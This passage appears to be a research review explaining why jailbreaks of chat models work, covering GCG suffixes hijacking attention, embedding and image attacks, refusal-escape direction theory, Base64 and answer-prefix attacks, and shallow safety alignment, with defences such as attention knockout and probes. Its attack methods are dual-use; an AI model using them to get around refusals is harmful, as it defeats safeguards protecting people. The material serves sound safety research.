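The scores of all the parts of a prompt sum to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 0), the request contributes (0, 1), and nothing else contributes. The total is (3, 1), so the suffix scores 9/10 and the request 1/10. The suffix's vector is three times as long as the request's, but its score is nine times as high, so a large gap in dominance can come from a smaller difference between the vectors.

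The comparison paired each of 30 harmful instructions with several kinds of suffix: random characters or words, an irrelevant fact, a formatting request, a demand to begin with a greeting, a handwritten jailbreak, and 100 GCG suffixes. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the dominance of the GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds. In one example, the harmful request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15 of 26. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this effect "hijacking".

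Random characters did not have this effect, and handwritten jailbreaks did not have it to the same degree. Since some handwritten jailbreaks still work, extreme dominance seems to be a feature of optimised suffixes rather than a requirement for defeating refusal.

Suffixes that dominated more also tended to work on more instructions. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation in layer 20 was a moderate 0.55 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which leaves most of the differences between suffixes unexplained. The correlation also held when the researchers measured dominance only in attempts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of a successful attack.

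To test whether the effect could be reversed, Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention weight and reduced the top 1 percent to a tenth of their size. They did this without using information about which tokens belonged to the suffix or how common those tokens were. On 1,500 prompts, attack success fell from about 60 percent to 9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, 16 percent for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU scores fell by at most one point, and scores on an instruction-following test by at most about two. Weakening the strongest contributions restored most refusals, which is good evidence that concentrated attention helps cause the failure.

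A suffix that follows the request also cannot change the hidden states at the request's own tokens, because the architecture makes each hidden state depend only on the current and earlier positions. Any sign of harm the model computed there remains, and the suffix can only affect whether later positions use it. The knockout results fit this well, since refusal returns once the template tokens can no longer use information from the suffix.

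Unlike a suffix, fragmentation changes the request's own tokens and therefore their hidden states. The late-layer refusal signal can then fail even if the template tokens attend to the request as usual, so results from suffixes may not apply to fragmented words.

### Where the hidden state ends up

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, mapped the hidden states of jailbreak prompts in four chat models. They chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, similar in length and format, and reduced the last-layer hidden states to the two dimensions in which these prompts varied most. On this map, they measured how far jailbreak prompts had moved along the line from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless one.

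The table gives their distances as percentages, with 0 at the harmful centre and 100 at the harmless centre. The rewritten prompts come from PAIR, a method in which a second language model rephrases the request in readable text.

| Model | Original request | Failed suffix | Successful suffix | Failed rewrite | Successful rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20% | 50% | 59% | 68% |
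| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17% | 53% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45% | 48% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

In all four models, successful suffixes moved requests further towards the harmless group than failed ones did, though the difference was small in Llama 3 and Gemma. Requests with successful suffixes moved about halfway to that group. This may only show where refusal starts to fail, because the search ended at its first success, but Lin and colleagues report that the general pattern held without this stopping rule.

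However, a prompt can be fairly close to the harmless group on this line and still not get a harmful answer. In every model, the average failed rewrite was closer to that group than the average successful suffix. Some failed rewrites may have lost the original request, since Lin and colleagues also counted unrelated answers as failures.

Gemma 7B is awkward in another way, because its representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlap heavily. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of explicit safety training. But Arditi and colleagues list it among the models trained on preferences, and they could control its refusals with a single direction. Evidently, the two kinds of prompts can overlap in most dimensions and still differ clearly in the one that matters for refusal.

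For Llama 2 7B, the map's two dimensions also account for only about half of the variation among the 200 reference prompts. A jailbreak prompt could therefore appear between the two groups on the map and still be far from both in the remaining dimensions. The map supports the claim that successful attacks move towards harmless requests in one respect, but it can't show that they end up among those requests.

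Research on other kinds of jailbreak supports the same conclusion. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that misleading representations accompanied changes in key internal circuits across seven attack strategies and five models. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) investigated whether semantically dissimilar jailbreaks share a mechanism. They extracted a direction from one class of jailbreak and used it to weaken others. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's perception of harm. If the same direction can be used to counter unrelated attacks, what those attacks share is unlikely to be a particular set of odd tokens.

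*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reached a different conclusion for models that accept images as well as text. It measured distances in the full space and found that jailbroken states occupy a region well separated from the states for both refused and harmless inputs. Images may produce shifts that text suffixes do not, so the result may not apply to gibberish text, but it does show how a state could look harmless along one direction and unusual overall. The probes that recognise optimised prompts in ordinary text models suggest something similar.

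The jailbreak's odd format may also account for much of the distance between jailbreaks and plain harmless requests. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this with Llama 3 8B by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones with similar wording, then applying the same disguise to both. One disguise scrambled the request for the model to reconstruct, and the other placed it inside a programming task. They trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless requests using the hidden state at the last prompt token. The probes were almost perfect on undisguised requests but only about 80 percent accurate on disguised ones.

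Both the harmful and the harmless requests were disguised, so the probes could not use the disguise to tell them apart. Their 80 percent accuracy is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some information about harm remained at that position, but it was much less distinct. This is better evidence that the model confuses disguised harmful requests with disguised harmless ones than that it moves all harmful requests to a remote region of their own. Neither disguise was a gibberish suffix, so the result may not hold for those suffixes.

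### Recognising harm without refusing

A weak refusal signal could mean that the model hasn't recognised harm, or that it has but doesn't act on it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured recognition and refusal separately, by calculating a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's message and a refusal direction at a template token after it. *Minionese* credits this distinction to Zhao and colleagues (2025). In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and differ most in the late layers, where a prompt can activate one without the other.

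Chua and colleagues then compared three readable attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. DAN, which gives the model a persona without rules, suppressed refusal but left harm recognition active. PAIR's rewrites suppressed harm recognition, while the refusal direction stayed active. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both and produced states close to those of harmless prompts. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B.

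The PAIR result is surprising because the model complied even though its refusal direction was active. It also conflicts with the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress refusal before the answer begins. One direction in one late layer may not capture everything that determines whether a model refuses. PAIR's effect on harm recognition does agree with Lin and colleagues' map, where PAIR's rewrites came closest to the harmless group.

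The harmfulness and refusal signals partly returned while the model was answering, but evidently too late to stop the answer. Over the first 32 tokens of a harmful answer, both signals were about as strong with DAN and PAIR prompts as in other harmful answers, and moderate with CodeAttack prompts.

Chua and colleagues used these findings to train models in which harmfulness and refusal activate together, both at the prompt and during the answer. This reduced the average success of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in both models, without increasing over-refusal. The training also rewarded the text of refusals directly, so the improvement isn't a clean test of whether the missing link between harmfulness and refusal caused the failures.

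The study left out optimised suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. Arditi and colleagues mention an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that such suffixes do not greatly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Since the suffixes also suppress the refusal signal, this would make them more like DAN than PAIR. The comparison is tentative because the two findings come from different models and methods.

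A model given a jailbreak prompt can still recognize that the request is harmful, at least when the task calls for it. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) examined 100 jailbreak prompts whose hidden states had moved away from the harmful side. Adding an instruction to judge the request instead of answering it moved the states back towards that side in all three models tested.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that template tokens can have the same effect in the middle of an answer. They interrupted harmful answers and inserted the assistant header, the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. Linear probes on the hidden states at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. The last token of the unfinished answer was far less informative, and became even less informative as the answer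 grew longer.

This helps reconcile two results that seem to disagree. *Align in Depth* also reports that harmful and harmless answers become harder to tell apart as the answer continues, but it examined the answer's own tokens. The information can fade there but remain at earlier positions, from which a newly inserted header can receive it through attention. A hidden state that shows little sign of harm therefore does not mean the model has lost the information.

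Inserting the header often made the model refuse even without a probe. This suggests that the model uses the information the probe detects, which a successful probe alone would not show. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text were placed at the start of its answer. With the header inserted, it refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens. Stopping an answer when the probe detected harm reduced the average success of several prompt attacks, including GCG suffixes, from over 50 percent to under 3 percent.

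These results are strongest after the model has begun to answer. By then it can detect harm in its own words, so the results don't prove that it detected harm in the prompt. In a projection of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, harmful and harmless conversations were still mixed immediately after the prompt and separated only as the answer got longer.

Yet the model's hidden state just before it starts answering can predict what it will do. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) trained a probe on the last input token of 300 prompts given to a model under different personas. The probe scored a randomly chosen successful jailbreak higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 97 percent of the time. This probe predicts whether the model will comply, whereas the other probes detect whether the request is harmful. A hidden state can strongly indicate compliance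 but only weakly indicate harmfulness, which is what one would expect if the attack has already affected refusal before the answer starts.

### Is the model in unfamiliar territory?

If optimised suffixes worked by taking the hidden state into unexplored space, those that moved it furthest from its usual position should be the most effective, whatever the direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, provide a fairly direct test. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four chat models and tried them on requests for which the search had not optimised them. For each combination, they divided the change in the hidden state into two parts:

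$$\text{push}=a\cdot r-a'\cdot r,\qquad \text{sideways shift}=\lVert a'_{\perp}-a_{\perp}\rVert$$

Here *a* is the hidden state without the suffix, *a*′ is the state with it, and *r* is the refusal direction. The symbol ⊥ marks the part of a state perpendicular to that direction. In the two-coordinate example, a suffix that moved a request from (4, 2) to (1, 2) would have a push of 9 and no sideways shift. A suffix that moved it from (4, 2) to (4, 9) would have no push and a sideways shift of 7. The second suffix would move the request further than the first, but no closer to the harmless side.

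The suffixes that worked on new requests were mainly those that pushed strongly away from refusal. Sideways shifts had a smaller effect, which varied between models. Similarity between the new request and the original one explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success, so the suffixes mostly did not depend on the meaning of a particular request. These are correlations, and a large sideways shift does not necessarily lead to an empty region, but the pattern is the opposite of what the "lost" explanation predicts.

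The evidence fits a narrower kind of unfamiliarity. Refusal training may include few harmful requests followed by text that draws nearly all the attention away from them, so the model may never learn to keep refusing in that situation. This would be a gap in training coverage, even though the model has understood the request and its refusal signal resembles the one for harmless prompts.

Rare tokens could still contribute by attracting attention unusually well. This might explain why Geiping and colleagues' search on Llama 2 kept returning the same few glitch tokens. Comparing the dominance of rare and common tokens within successful suffixes would test this. Any such advantage isn't enough by itself, since suffixes made of random tokens rarely take over the template tokens the way optimised ones do.

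## Changing the embedding vectors directly

During training, a text-only model receives only vectors from its embedding table, because text cannot supply any others. But its layers can process any vectors, so someone who sets the vectors directly can give the model inputs that could not have appeared in training. These inputs are an extreme case for testing the rarity explanation.

### Vectors that match no token

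In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attached extra vectors to harmful requests and adjusted them until the model began to comply. This is much easier than searching over text because a vector, unlike a token, can change in steps small enough for the slope of the loss to be a reliable guide. It also helps that there are many numbers to adjust, 81,920 in the case of 20 vectors with 4,096 numbers each.

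The attack succeeded on every request against five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and against Llama 3 70B. Two of the smaller models had received extra training to resist adversarial inputs, and none of the three text attacks tested had worked on one of them, a version of Llama 3 8B. The scoring was generous, since an attack counted as successful if any of 20 outputs from different stages of the search was harmful. But a single set of vectors optimised on half of the HarmBench requests also succeeded on 91.6 to 97.5 percent of the other half, depending on the model.

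The altered vectors did not seem to disrupt the models' language. The answers had lower perplexity than normal ones, meaning their wording was more predictable to a language model. A test on harmless material also suggests that the models could still use what they had learned in training. Schwinn and colleagues took a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6 percent of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5 percent for the original model, and altered vectors raised this to 30.9 percent. Much of the gain may come from repeated attempts, since drawing 100 random answers per question without altered vectors reached 27.8 percent. Adding one vector worked at least as well as adding 20.

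These vectors do not translate directly into text. When the researchers replaced each vector with the nearest token's embedding, the attack stopped working. They had more success asking a Llama 2 model under attack to write jailbreaks in ordinary language. With 200 attempts per request, this method succeeded on 43.6 percent of new requests.

The attack requires the model's weights. A chat service accepts only text and looks up the vectors itself, and an attacker can't compute the gradient that guides the search without the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which worked on 88.8 percent of requests in the same study. Schwinn and colleagues argue that altering the vectors still matters for open models because it takes less computation than fine-tuning and needs no harmful training examples.

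All the successful vectors were new to the models, but novelty alone can't explain why they worked. Saglam and Kalogerias also fed models vectors that matched no token, and those vectors made the answers safer. Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on how far their vectors could move, so their results don't show whether an effective vector has to be far from ordinary embeddings.

### Images as continuous input

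Models that accept images give ordinary users a way to supply vectors from outside the table, and small changes to the pixels move those vectors almost continuously. Carlini and colleagues optimised images against four versions of three open systems and obtained the toxic text they wanted every time. One of the systems, Mini GPT-4, contains an unmodified copy of Vicuna, the model on which the text searches in the same paper had nearly always failed. The language model's weights were therefore no obstacle once the input was continuous. (Finding such an image still required the weights, even though showing it to a model does not.)

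The searches started from images of random noise, which are already strange inputs, but still needed to make small changes to them. This is only weak evidence against strangeness as the cause, because each search was for a particular phrase that noise alone was unlikely to produce by chance.

Carlini and colleagues predicted that better search methods would do the same with text. They had found that the existing methods failed on most puzzles with known solutions. To make the puzzles, they tried huge numbers of token sequences and looked for contexts that produced unlikely continuations. For example, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to close the bracket. They then tested whether the search methods could also find such a context. The better method solved 11.1 percent of the puzzles, and only 30.6 percent when it could use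 ten times as many tokens. Zou and colleagues' suffixes confirmed the prediction later in 2023.

### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) offers a theory of why such inputs exist. It treats a prompt as a point in a continuous space, with one coordinate for every number in the prompt's embeddings. A jailbreak is then a path from a point where the model refuses to one where it answers, along which the model still interprets the request as harmful.

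The theory assumes that each harmful input has a harm-sensitive subspace *U*, which contains the directions in which a small step changes that interpretation. Steps perpendicular to *U* leave it unchanged, at least to first order. Let *g* be the gradient of the model's refusal score with respect to the input. The refusal-escape direction is the part of *g* that lies outside *U*:

$$R = g - P_U\,g$$

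Here *P<sub>U</sub> g* is the projection of *g* onto *U*, the harm-sensitive directions. If *R* is zero, the refusal score responds only to harmfulness; otherwise, some steps change the refusal score without changing harmfulness. Chen and colleagues prove that when a step preserves harmfulness, only its component along *R* affects refusal to first order.

Suppose inputs had two coordinates, harmfulness was *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the refusal score was 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1. The model refuses when the score is positive. The gradient of the score is (2, 1) everywhere. The harm-sensitive subspace is the first axis, so the gradient's projection onto it is (2, 0), which leaves *R* = (0, 1). A request at (1.5, 1) scores +3, and the model refuses. Moving the request against *R* to (1.5, −3) lowers the score to −1, so the model answers, although harmfulness is still 1.5.

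The example also suggests why rounding to real tokens can undo an attack. If real tokens could only have *x*<sub>2</sub> values of 1, 0 or −1, the nearest point to (1.5, −3) would be (1.5, −1). The score there is +1, so the model would refuse again.

### Leakage and terminal sources

An escape direction can arise in two ways, which Chen and colleagues separate by following two things through the network. They push the harm-sensitive subspace forward from layer to layer, which gives a subspace *U<sub>t</sub>* at each step *t*. They also carry the refusal score's sensitivity backward from the final hidden state, as training does when it computes gradients. At each step they split this sensitivity into a part *A<sub>t</sub>* inside *U<sub>t</sub>* and a remainder *R<sub>t</sub>* outside it. The remainders obey

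$$R_t = B_t + J_t^{*}R_{t+1},\qquad B_t = P_{U_t^{\perp}}\big(J_t^{*}A_{t+1}\big),\qquad R_T = P_{U_T^{\perp}}Y$$

where *J<sub>t</sub>*\* carries a sensitivity back through layer *t*, ⊥ marks the directions perpendicular to a subspace, and *Y* is the direction in the final hidden state that determines refusal. *R<sub>T</sub>* is the terminal source, the part of *Y* that has nothing to do with harmfulness even at the end of the network. Each *B<sub>t</sub>* is a leakage source, which appears when a layer mixes something else into the signal for harmfulness. Carried back to the input and added together, the sources give exactly *R*.

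The two-coordinate score can come from either source. In one version, the model passes both coordinates on unchanged, and its final step computes 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1. This step uses *x*<sub>2</sub> alongside harmfulness, so the whole escape direction is terminal. In another version, an early layer replaces the first coordinate with *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>/2, and the final step computes 2*h* − 1. The final step depends only on the harm signal, but that signal already contains some of *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the whole escape direction is leakage. The two models refuse exactly the same inputs, but the first would need a repair to its final step and the second to its early layer.

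For models built like Llama, the theory divides the leakage further into contributions from normalisation, attention, the feed-forward part of each layer and the additions that join a layer's result to its input. Normalisation leakage, addition leakage and the terminal source are each nonzero almost everywhere unless a particular geometric condition holds exactly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention and feed-forward parts would have to cancel these three while also doing the work that makes the model useful.

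### The conflict between safety and usefulness

In their main theorem, *E<sub>h</sub>* is the function that the attention and feed-forward parts must compute around harmful inputs to remove every escape direction, and *E<sub>b</sub>* is the function they must compute around harmless inputs to preserve the intended answers. If *E<sub>h</sub>* and *E<sub>b</sub>* differ, no setting of the weights can satisfy both requirements exactly.

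The proof assumes that all these functions are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, on a connected region containing both kinds of input. The values of such a function on any small open patch determine it throughout that connected region. For example, a polynomial that equals *x*² between 1 and 2 equals *x*² everywhere. So if the weights produce *E<sub>h</sub>* throughout the harmful region, they also produce it in the harmless region. They can then match *E<sub>b</sub>* there only if *E<sub>h</sub>* and *E<sub>b</sub>* are the same function.

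The argument is valid, but it only rules out exact elimination. An analytic function can come extremely close to matching different functions in separate regions. For example, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−20*x*</sup>) is analytic, so it can't be exactly 0 for all *x* below −1 and exactly 1 for all *x* above 1, but it comes within about two billionths of both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing escape directions below a useful threshold may be enough in practice, and they leave the tradeoffs of doing so to future work.

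In the two-coordinate example, partial removal helps a lot. With a refusal score of 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1, a request at (1.5, 1) has to move 3 units along *x*<sub>2</sub> before the model answers. If training cut the coefficient of *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0.1, the request would have to move 21 units, and there might be no text that far away.

The theorem is also weaker for text than for freely chosen vectors. It requires the escape directions to vanish throughout an open region of embedding space, but prompts up to a given length are a finite set of separate points. Two different analytic functions can agree at any finite number of points, so the proof doesn't exclude a model that has no escape direction at any actual prompt. Even for open regions, the conflict depends on *E<sub>h</sub>* and *E<sub>b</sub>* being different, which Chen and colleagues consider likely but do not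 prove for real models. Usefulness also may not require one exact function, since a question about France can have many good answers.

### How much the experiments test

The experiments covered five models (two sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.1 8B) and five attacks. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers collected 100 pairs of prompts, 2,500 in all. Each pair consisted of a request the model refused and a jailbreak version it answered. The researchers connected the two prompts in each pair with a straight line through embedding space. Where the jailbreak had extra tokens, they filled the gaps in the original request with all-zero vectors.

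To calculate *R*, Chen and colleagues needed stand-ins for refusal and harmfulness. For refusal, they used the difference between the model's next-token scores after the jailbreak and after the original request. For harmfulness, they used a single direction, the gradient of that refusal score at the original request. As they point out, this makes the escape direction at the original request zero by construction. They justify the choice by assuming that refusal of a plain harmful request depends mainly on its harmfulness.

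*R* was no longer zero after the researchers added the zero vectors, but nearly any model that reads its whole prompt would give this result. The stand-in for harmfulness has no component at the added positions, so any effect they have on the refusal score counts as an escape direction. Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> stands for the original request, *x*<sub>2</sub> for an added token, and the true harmfulness is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>/2. A refusal score of 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1 then depends on harmfulness alone, so the true escape direction is zero. The stand-in, fixed before *x*<sub>2</sub> was added, would still give an escape direction of (0, 1).

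The zero vectors may also exaggerate the size of *R*, because normalisation magnifies a change more when the vector is small. When embedding coordinates typically measure 0.02 and ε is 0.00001, normalisation multiplies a small change by about 49 at an ordinary token and about 316 at an all-zero one.

The second main result is that *R* accounted for nearly all of the local change in the refusal score along the paths. For GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, this too follows from the set-up. These attacks keep the original request and put other text around it, so only the vectors of the added text change on their paths. The stand-in for harmfulness covers only the positions of the original request, so these paths can't move along it, and *R* has to account for all of the change. The other two attacks, TAP and ReNeLLM, are more informative because they rewrite the request, so their results could have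 come out differently. Their ratios were also close to 1.

Terminal sources contributed most consistently in both analyses, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a side channel that affects refusal without going through harmfulness. But a one-dimensional stand-in would probably produce a large terminal source even without such a channel. By the end of the network, a change to the request has altered the hidden states at many positions, while *Y* involves only the last position, so the change is unlikely to line up with *Y*.

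Many jailbreaks of the Qwen3 models succeeded within the first 5 percent of the path, while those of the other models typically needed 20 to 60 percent. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that very small changes can defeat Qwen3's refusals. However, normalisation amplifies the added vectors while they are still short, so the change may be larger than it looks. The judge also checked only whether the model had refused, so a muddled reply to these half-formed inputs would have counted as a success.

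The study doesn't compare its jailbreaks with failed attacks or harmless rewrites. It needs these comparisons because the refusal score comes from the difference between the two ends of each path, and the jailbreak end always scores as less like refusal. Two harmless questions treated the same way would also show a "shift". Chen and colleagues list these comparisons as future work, along with a test of whether suppressing *R* makes attacks fail. The results show that added text can influence whether a model refuses, which was already clear. They don't show that harmfulness stays constant when this happens.

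Studies that measure harmfulness separately from refusal better support the theory's basic premise. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found the two signals at different token positions and reported that steering a model along the refusal direction may leave its judgement of harmfulness unchanged. Chua and colleagues found a similar separation in five model families. Calculating *R* with a harmfulness direction from studies like these would be a fairer test, because *R* would no longer be zero by design at the original request.

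### Escape directions without rare inputs

The definition of a refusal-escape direction requires only that refusal depends on something that harmfulness does not depend on. This can be true of an everyday prompt, and how often an input occurs is not part of the definition. In the two-coordinate example, a mildly harmful request at (0.6, 0) has a refusal score of 0.2, and a small step to (0.6, −0.3) lowers the score to −0.1. Both points could lie well within the range of ordinary text. Of the five attacks in the experiments, only GCG produces gibberish. The others use readable templates or rewrites, and the analysis treats all five alike.

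Rarity could still help explain why a model has such a direction. If every request in the safety training had *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, the scores 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1 and 2*x*<sub>1</sub> would agree on all of them, so the training loss would be the same for both, even though only the second still gives a refusal at (1.5, −3). But this requires only that harmful requests with *x*<sub>2</sub> = −3 were missing from the safety data. The value −3 could be common in harmless text, and every token in the prompt could be well trained.

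## Why refusal training does not generalise to these inputs

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why refusal fails on prompts that a model otherwise handles well. Safety training may not cover the prompt, or refusing may conflict with other things the model has learned. The conflict could remain even if the safety data had no gaps.

### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

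Mismatched generalisation occurs when an input, such as a harmful request in Hindi, is within the range of pretraining but outside the range of safety training. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read it during pretraining, while safety datasets probably contain few encoded requests.

Competing objectives are a different problem. A chat model has learned to predict likely text and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, a user may give a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin. Once the model has followed it, a refusal may be an unlikely continuation. The model's training then strongly favours continuing the answer, even if the model has detected the harm.

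Wei and colleagues tested 30 kinds of prompt on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3 percent of the unmodified requests. Telling it to begin its answer agreeably raised this to 22 percent, but telling it to begin with "Hello!" raised it only to 6 percent. Adding rules that made refusals hard to phrase raised it to 25 percent, while reversing those rules lowered it to zero. The "Hello!" and reversed-rule controls were similar in form to the prompts that worked, so the content of the instructions must have mattered.

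The Base64 attack, the researchers' leading example of mismatched generalisation, also seems to depend on how the answer opens. When both the request and the answer were encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 34 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 38 percent. When only the request was encoded, the figures were 9 and 0 percent. The researchers suggest that encoding the answer makes the attack more effective partly because it removes the familiar words that open a refusal.

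GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was safer in this test because it mostly couldn't read Base64. It gave harmful answers 3 percent of the time and unclear ones 91 percent. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't fix the problem, since larger models can read more kinds of input and safety training has to cover all of them. They also expect competing objectives to persist, because the training balances safety against staying close to the pretrained model.

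They could not inspect the safety data of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence for a gap is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still presented the two failure modes as a hypothesis and said the specific causes were not well enough understood.

### Where the odd inputs fit

Fragmented words and non-canonical tokenizations are the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation among these inputs. Models can often recover the meaning, yet a scan of public safety datasets found no deliberately fragmented prompts. But models also misread many fragmented words, and in those cases neither their understanding nor their refusals have generalised.

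The trailing space is closer to competing objectives, since the numbered list it prompts competes with refusal at the first token of the answer.

Competing objectives and a gap in the safety data each partly explain why optimised suffixes work. The search for a suffix usually aims to make the model likely to open its response agreeably, as a readable instruction might. But the suffix contains no readable instruction, so it is hard to say which objective competes with safety. The gap in the safety data doesn't fully explain the effect either, since random strings also fall in that gap and usually don't prevent refusal.

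Severely under-trained tokens fit neither description well. Mismatched generalisation requires a model that can handle the input, but the model can barely interpret these tokens, even if it can interpret the rest of the request. The tokens also give no instruction that could conflict with safety. Freely chosen embedding vectors do not meet the definition of mismatched generalisation either, because no vector from outside the embedding table occurred in pretraining.

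Combining several techniques makes the causes even harder to separate. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the hypothesis that together they go beyond what safety training covers. The best combination in *Jailbroken* had a 94 percent success rate on GPT-4, but it included both an encoding and instructions about how the response should begin, so its success could come from either failure mode or both.

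### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that many different attacks exploit one weakness. Safety training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

To measure it, they paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model. They gave a chat model and its base version the same request *x* and the same first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer, then compared their predictions for the next token:

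$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\Vert\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the chat model's predictions differ from those of a model without safety training much more at the first few positions of a harmful answer than later on. Once the answer is under way, the two models predict almost the same text.

Safety training may change little beyond the first words of an answer because a short refusal phrase is usually enough to make the rest safe. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but only 2.1 percent when researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had learned from ordinary text that such an opening rarely leads to help. Safety training can therefore produce safe behaviour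 on its own examples by teaching little more than the opening.

The probability of a harmful answer *h* shows why this is fragile:

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\,P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> is the first token of the answer and *h*<sub>>1</sub> is the rest. Suppose that a base model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the rest, given that token, a probability of 0.2, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and doesn't change the second, the answer's probability drops to 0.0002. But any input that restores the first probability to 0.5 without affecting the second brings the whole answer back to 0.1. The input doesn't have to hide the request or contain anything unusual to do this.

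Neither standard training method gives the model much practice at refusing after it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful text and then refuse. When training instead rewards or penalises the model's own answers, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer that it would need to correct.

Qi and colleagues got Llama 2 to produce harmful answers 42.1 percent of the time by supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent of the time by supplying the first 40. When they supplied no tokens and sampled answers under a range of settings, they got harmful answers to 54.9 percent of the requests. The requests were in plain English, so unusual input cannot explain these failures. Sampling occasionally picks a first word that does not begin a refusal.

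Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the opening of a response matters. Training Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 percent. The rate rose only to 4.6 percent when training strongly penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and penalised changes for later tokens much less.

However, the opening doesn't seem to explain the full effect of optimised suffixes. The researchers trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a refusal often followed the beginning of a harmful answer. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first five tokens of the answer fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, but that of GCG suffixes on the same set of requests fell only from 36.5 to 18.4 percent. One possible reason is that the search for a suffix, unlike a fixed opening, can adapt to the retrained model. But Ben-Tov and colleagues,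 who did no retraining, also found that suffixes did more than produce an agreeable opening.

### Under-trained positions in the answer

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the later parts of an answer as "undertrained regions". These regions are positions in the response and are unrelated to under-trained tokens, which are entries in the vocabulary. For example, a full stop near the end of an answer can be in an undertrained region even though its embedding is among the best trained in the model.

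In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence from the base model was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 later. Bach and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which is stronger for early tokens. An early token influences the prediction of every token after it, so the parameters involved receive corrections from many parts of the loss, while a late token influences few other predictions.

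To find where learning is incomplete, researchers looked for "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words. Their existence alone is weak evidence of incomplete learning, because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any difference between the models means the base model must favour some tokens. Their number also falls over the course of harmless answers, from about 30 to 25, as it does in harmful contexts, from about 45 to 35. Some of the pattern therefore seems to come from chat training in general. Differences between releases may also contribute, because the comparison used a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 chat model.

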